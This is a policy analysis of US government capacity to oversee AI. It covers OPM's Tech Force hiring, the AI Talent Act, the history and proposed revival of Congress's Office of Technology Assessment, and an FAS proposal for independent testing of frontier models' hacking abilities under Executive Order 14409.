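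Before Tech Force began, FAS and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, reviewed two OPM hiring memos from May 2025. They welcomed shared candidate lists, shorter resumes and less use of self-assessment. They objected to essay questions about the president's executive orders, which they said amounted to a partisan loyalty test, and to a rule that agency leaders or their designees approve every selection. They also noted that the memos provided no money and that OPM had lost nearly all of its enterprise data analytics team. That loss would make it harder to maintain the kind of dashboards Bonner had recommended.

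### Tech Force so far

OPM released the first shared certificates for Tech Force in March 2026 (Federal News Network, 2026). FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reported that they covered 353 software engineering roles and 201 data science roles. By May, Tech Force had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that the number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by November 17, half the goal for the first class. OPM had originally planned to have the full class in place by September. Kupor, OPM's director, said the program was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

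Agencies selected hundreds of people, which partly answers the FAS essay's question about whether they would select anyone. The essay also suggested that Tech Force was doing well because OPM's leadership was paying close attention to it, and such attention may not last. The gap between hiring and starting work in May fits the complaint that coordination ends too early. In June, the Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said onboarding took too long. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security program, wrote in August that veterans' preference had made hiring for Tech Force difficult. The FAS essay had raised the same problem and suggested that clearer guidance would help only a little.

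Tech Force has about twice as many people at work as the Biden surge reported after a year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Tech Force recruits software engineers, cybersecurity staff and project managers as well as AI specialists. OPM has not said how many of the 500 work on AI. The Tech Force recruits also joined a smaller workforce. Federal News Network reported in March that more than 386,000 employees had left the government since January 2025, while agencies had hired about 123,000. Information technology management was among the fields with the most departures.

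Most Tech Force members will leave within two years unless they find another federal job. The Digital Corps, by contrast, was designed to lead to a permanent post. A House bill would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

### The AI Talent Act

Members of both parties introduced a broader proposal, the AI Talent Act, in Congress on December 10, 2025. The bill would set up technology and AI hiring teams in agencies and allow OPM to create a central one, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Bipartisan and Bicameral Bill to Recruit Top AI Talent to Federal Government* (2025). Subject experts could design and run skills tests, agencies could share lists and assessments, and automated self-assessments would be phased out over five years, with limited exceptions.

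Several of these provisions match FAS's recommendations, but FAS was not among the three organizations that Jacobs's office listed as endorsing the bill, and it has no documented position on it. Agencies can already share lists, so permission alone would not make them hire from one. The bill's hiring teams could help, though the FAS author warns that such teams achieve little without their own budget and authority over hiring.

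By June 2026, the House version had not moved past the Oversight Committee, which received it the day it was introduced, according to *AI Talent Act* (2025) from the bill tracker wtfvote.us. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

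## Whether AI oversight depends on government capacity

FAS wants agencies to hire faster because it thinks government cannot oversee AI without technical staff of its own. It makes this argument in pieces, across several essays and memos. Put together, it runs:

1. Overseeing AI means judging technical claims, such as whether a model can break into computer systems or whether its safeguards hold.
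2. Officials who cannot judge those claims have to rely on people who can, and many of those people work for the companies under oversight.
3. Rules that rest on the companies' word will fail, so government needs its own experts.

The government can enforce some rules without experts. An official who knows no machine learning can check whether a company filed an incident report on time, but not whether the report is accurate.

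In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn cites AI firms' lobbyists taking draft bills around Congress as evidence that officials depend on companies. One of the bills would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A lawmaker would need to know a fair amount about AI to judge whether anyone could foresee such a risk before release. But lobbying does not prove dependence, since lawmakers also hear from universities and FAS itself, and the TechCongress fellowship places technologists in their offices.

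### Pahlka's cascade of rigidity

FAS calls its work on staffing "government capacity". The more common term is state capacity, which Pahlka (2024) defines in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* as "the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals". Pahlka had become an FAS senior fellow the year before, but she wrote the essay as a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, for the collection *The Digitalist Papers*.

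Pahlka describes a "cascade of rigidity", in which a sensible law leaves less room for discretion at each level of the bureaucracy it passes down through. The Federal Information Security Management Act, for example, gives agencies a list of about 300 security controls, from which a competent team should pick the ones that suit its software. But the team cannot launch until officials at several levels have signed off, and most of them lack the expertise to tell which controls matter. A skipped control will look like negligence if something goes wrong, so one cautious compliance officer can insist on all 300. The team then spends months or even years on irrelevant controls and has less time for testing, which would have made the software safer.

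Pahlka feared that officials would apply the safeguards in Biden's 2023 AI order too rigidly. She describes an official responsible for a health data program who told researchers that certain programs submitting data could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out basic mathematical analysis. Pahlka compares arguing over how strict the rules should be to obsessing over the safety features of cars while neglecting driver education. She would rather Congress ask what keeps an agency from doing its job and which of those constraints Congress could remove.

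Pahlka limits the essay to AI that government uses, so it supports FAS's argument about overseeing companies only by analogy. The analogy is strongest for agencies' dependence on vendors. Most officials who are asked what they might use AI for simply ask their vendors, she writes, and an agency that asks vendors what to buy may well ask them what is safe. The analogy is weaker for officials' discretion, because a company can challenge a regulator's decision in court, where a fixed checklist is easier to defend than an expert's judgment. Some rigidity would therefore probably survive even in an agency full of experts. Pahlka's evidence is mostly anecdotes from her own long experience, and she doesn't measure how often the cascade happens.

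### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress had its own technical staff for more than two decades. In the 1960s, the committees that oversaw federal research spending got much of their advice from the executive agencies that would spend the money. Representatives Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, and Charles Mosher, a Republican, wanted Congress to have its own source of advice. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to provide early indications of the likely benefits and harms of new technology.

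OTA's governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, and a nonvoting director. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), only the board, the director or a committee chair could start a study, though a chair could act for the senior minority member or for a majority of the committee. A council of ten outsiders and the heads of two other congressional agencies advised the board. OTA's budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars. It produced roughly 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

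Kohn uses a 1995 report on fish and hydropower dams to show how an OTA study worked. A House committee asked how well various technologies helped fish get past dams. OTA assembled an advisory panel with members from government science, the energy industry, conservation and fisheries. The report described where the evidence was disputed, then listed options for Congress without recommending one.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took years to earn trust. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the agency. The board then gave the director control over hiring and the choice of advisory panels. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defense, and OTA refused.

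Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, amid a wider effort to shrink government. Critics mainly charged that it duplicated the work of other organizations, and some also called it slow, costly or biased. FAS's writers differ on why it was vulnerable. Kohn thinks it was easy to close because it was redundant, and that congressional staff had come to take it for granted. Erica Goldman, director of policy entrepreneurship at FAS, argues in its *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that too few members of Congress used it.

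Goldman draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that scientific advice shapes decisions when it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to the decision at hand. They also found that efforts to improve one of these usually weaken the others. In Goldman's view, OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience. Her explanation fits the rules on who could order a study, since an ordinary member of Congress had no right to one.

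This history complicates FAS's argument. Congress had the independent experts that FAS says it needs, and gave them up. Hiring experts does not guarantee that lawmakers will consult them or keep funding them when budgets are tight.

### Too slow or too shallow

Congress still has two research bodies that cover technology. The Congressional Research Service answers individual members' questions on every subject, and Kohn compares it to a help desk. She thinks AI is too complex for one of its reports. GAO, the congressional audit office, can go deeper, but she says it takes about a year to produce a report, and the technology has changed by then. Neither has what Kohn considers OTA's main asset, a board of lawmakers from both parties.

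OTA's critics also complained about its speed, which weakens that argument for a separate body. GAO has also expanded its technology work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then opened a dedicated office with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes GAO as concerned primarily with evaluating ongoing programs and does not mention this office. The board is a better argument for a separate body, since lawmakers who help govern an office may be more willing to believe its findings.

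### The bill to bring it back

On October 29, 2026, Representatives Mark Takano, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill with three other Democrats to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Will (2026) reported in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It would also conduct longer assessments and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work.

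The bill specifies no funding. Will says the most recent request was for $6 million, which is less than a fifth of OTA's 1995 budget even before adjusting for inflation since 2019. Money has been the obstacle all along, because Congress never repealed the 1972 act and could reopen OTA by funding it. In 2019 the House voted for $6 million, but the final law left it out. When Takano and Obernolte introduced their bill, Congress had about two months left to pass it. Similar bills in earlier sessions did not advance.

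Two draft bills propose cheaper ways to strengthen Congress's technical expertise. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from July, would make GAO's technology office permanent by law. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a science and technology adviser to Congress and draw the adviser and deputy from GAO's technology office and the Congressional Research Service. Both drafts still needed sponsors when they came out.

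The revived office might bring in scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year each. They would have current knowledge, but relying on engineers who expect to return to AI companies is a poor way to reduce dependence on those companies. The 1972 act also barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities. An office with the same limit could help Congress weigh what companies say about a model, but it could not test the model itself.

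### Fellows and outside assessors

FAS also tries to supply ideas for overseeing AI. More than 3,700 people applied to its policy entrepreneurship program, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (FAS, 2026). The chosen fellows are working on topics including how to evaluate advanced models for government use and how to build a workforce for AI safety.

The Federation of American Scientists' AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship pays $5,000 for about five hours of work a week from September 30, 2026 to February 28, 2027. Unlike Impact Fellows, these fellows do not work in government. Each writes one policy memo and tries to win support for it. The number of applicants shows strong interest in AI policy, but it is poor evidence that thousands of experts would take a full-time federal job.

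An FAS memo on evaluation, *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, is a detailed example of such a proposal. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), write classified benchmarks, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold. The government asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before the models go to "trusted partners", organizations selected to use them early.

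The memo objects that the NSA both helps write the test and decides which models have passed, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Such mistakes could delay a harmless model or allow a dangerous one to be released without safeguards. The memo proposes that the Defense Department assign the testing to federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government. A center would test the model on isolated computers and report whether it exceeded each threshold, fell short or gave an unclear result. The NSA's director would still make the decision.

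The memo estimates that the needed capacity would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It suggests 20 to 30 staff-years for 15 to 30 evaluations, or roughly one staff-year per model. To finish within 30 days, about a dozen people would have to work on each model at once. The memo acknowledges that these are rough guesses.

The government already has a body for testing AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the Commerce Department. The memo does not select it, partly because its budget and staff may be too small to test enough models in time. This supports FAS's argument more directly than any evidence about lobbyists.

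The proposed assessors would be independent of AI companies, which could not pay them. They would be less independent of the government's decision-maker, because the Defense Department would fund them and the NSA is part of that department. The memo concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" and argues only that they would improve on the present arrangement.

### Staff who can speak up

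Government experts are of little use if they are afraid to report bad news. FAS is concerned that Schedule Policy/Career could silence technical staff. President Trump created this job category in his first term and revived it under a new name in January 2025. It covers career officials whose work influences policy and removes most of their protections against dismissal. An evaluator in this category might hesitate to report that a model the White House favored was unsafe.

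The administration argues that officials who shape policy should answer to an elected president. That principle is reasonable for choosing between policies, but whether a model's safeguards work is a question of fact. How much the change matters for AI depends on how many technical posts agencies move into the new category. Temporary staff have little protection anyway, and most of the AI specialists hired under Biden lost their jobs in 2025 without the new category being used.

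### Do rules have to wait for staff?

FAS does not ask the government to wait until it has enough experts before making AI rules, which might take a long time. In its response to the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, FAS opposed blocking state AI laws while no national standards existed, because states could work out good practice in the meantime. It also warned that the plan would remain "aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines".

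A legal duty can create capacity. Biden's order led agencies to hire AI specialists within months, probably because they had deadlines and permission to hire quickly. But a duty without money may create none. The 1972 act, for example, still authorizes an office that has had no staff for three decades. A duty can also create a post without the expertise to support it. Biden's order required agencies to have chief AI officers, but Pahlka found that much of their work was approving purchases and writing more guidance, because staff in the programs below them had too little expertise to ask for anything else.

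Even excellent assessors are limited if they lack legal powers. Participation under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so they can test only the models that developers agree to hand over. If a company refuses, a law requiring access would help the government more than hiring another engineer.

### Auditors and reserves

The memo on Executive Order 14409 weakens the last step of FAS's argument. If research centers can test models for the NSA, the experts do not all have to be government employees, but they must be independent of the companies. Someone inside the agency must also know enough to set the task and question the results. OTA similarly relied heavily on contractors and expert panels, and Congress capped OTA's staff at between 130 and 143 people for most of the office's existence.

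A reserve of experts whom agencies could call up in an emergency would cost less than permanent staff. It would suit sudden incidents better than routine inspection, which depends on knowing a company's earlier models and promises. Many of the best candidates would also work for AI companies, so the government would have to check them for conflicts of interest before an emergency.

Loren DeJonge Schulman, FAS's director of government capacity, made a related criticism in a conversation published by FAS. She called talent "the final constraint on innovation" and said that existing programs that rotate scientists through government do not let it accumulate the knowledge it needs for lasting change. She was discussing federal science, but the criticism also applies to FAS's Impact Fellowship and to the two-year terms of Tech Force.

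### Oversight or adoption

Alex Engler pointed out during the Schmidt dispute that even permanent experts might spend their time on something other than oversight, and much of the case for capacity supports his point. Pahlka wants competent staff mainly so that agencies can use AI well. FAS recommended that the AI Action Plan speed up adoption as well as make AI secure and trustworthy. In U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Representative Sean Casten, a sponsor of the OTA bill, asked how many revolutionary technologies Congress had failed to fund.

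Overseeing AI and buying it overlap when the government is the customer. Another FAS memo calls for standard tests of the AI models that the Defense Department buys, to find their failures before anyone relies on them in the field. The people who run those tests protect the public from bad systems and help the department buy good ones sooner.

The skills agencies need to use AI overlap less with those needed to oversee companies' most advanced models. Pahlka argues that agencies mostly need people who understand a public service and can apply existing AI tools to it, and that many such people have relatively modest technical skills. They could help a benefits office a great deal, but few could tell whether a new model can break into a power grid. An agency could meet its hiring target with them and still have nobody who can check a developer's safety claims.
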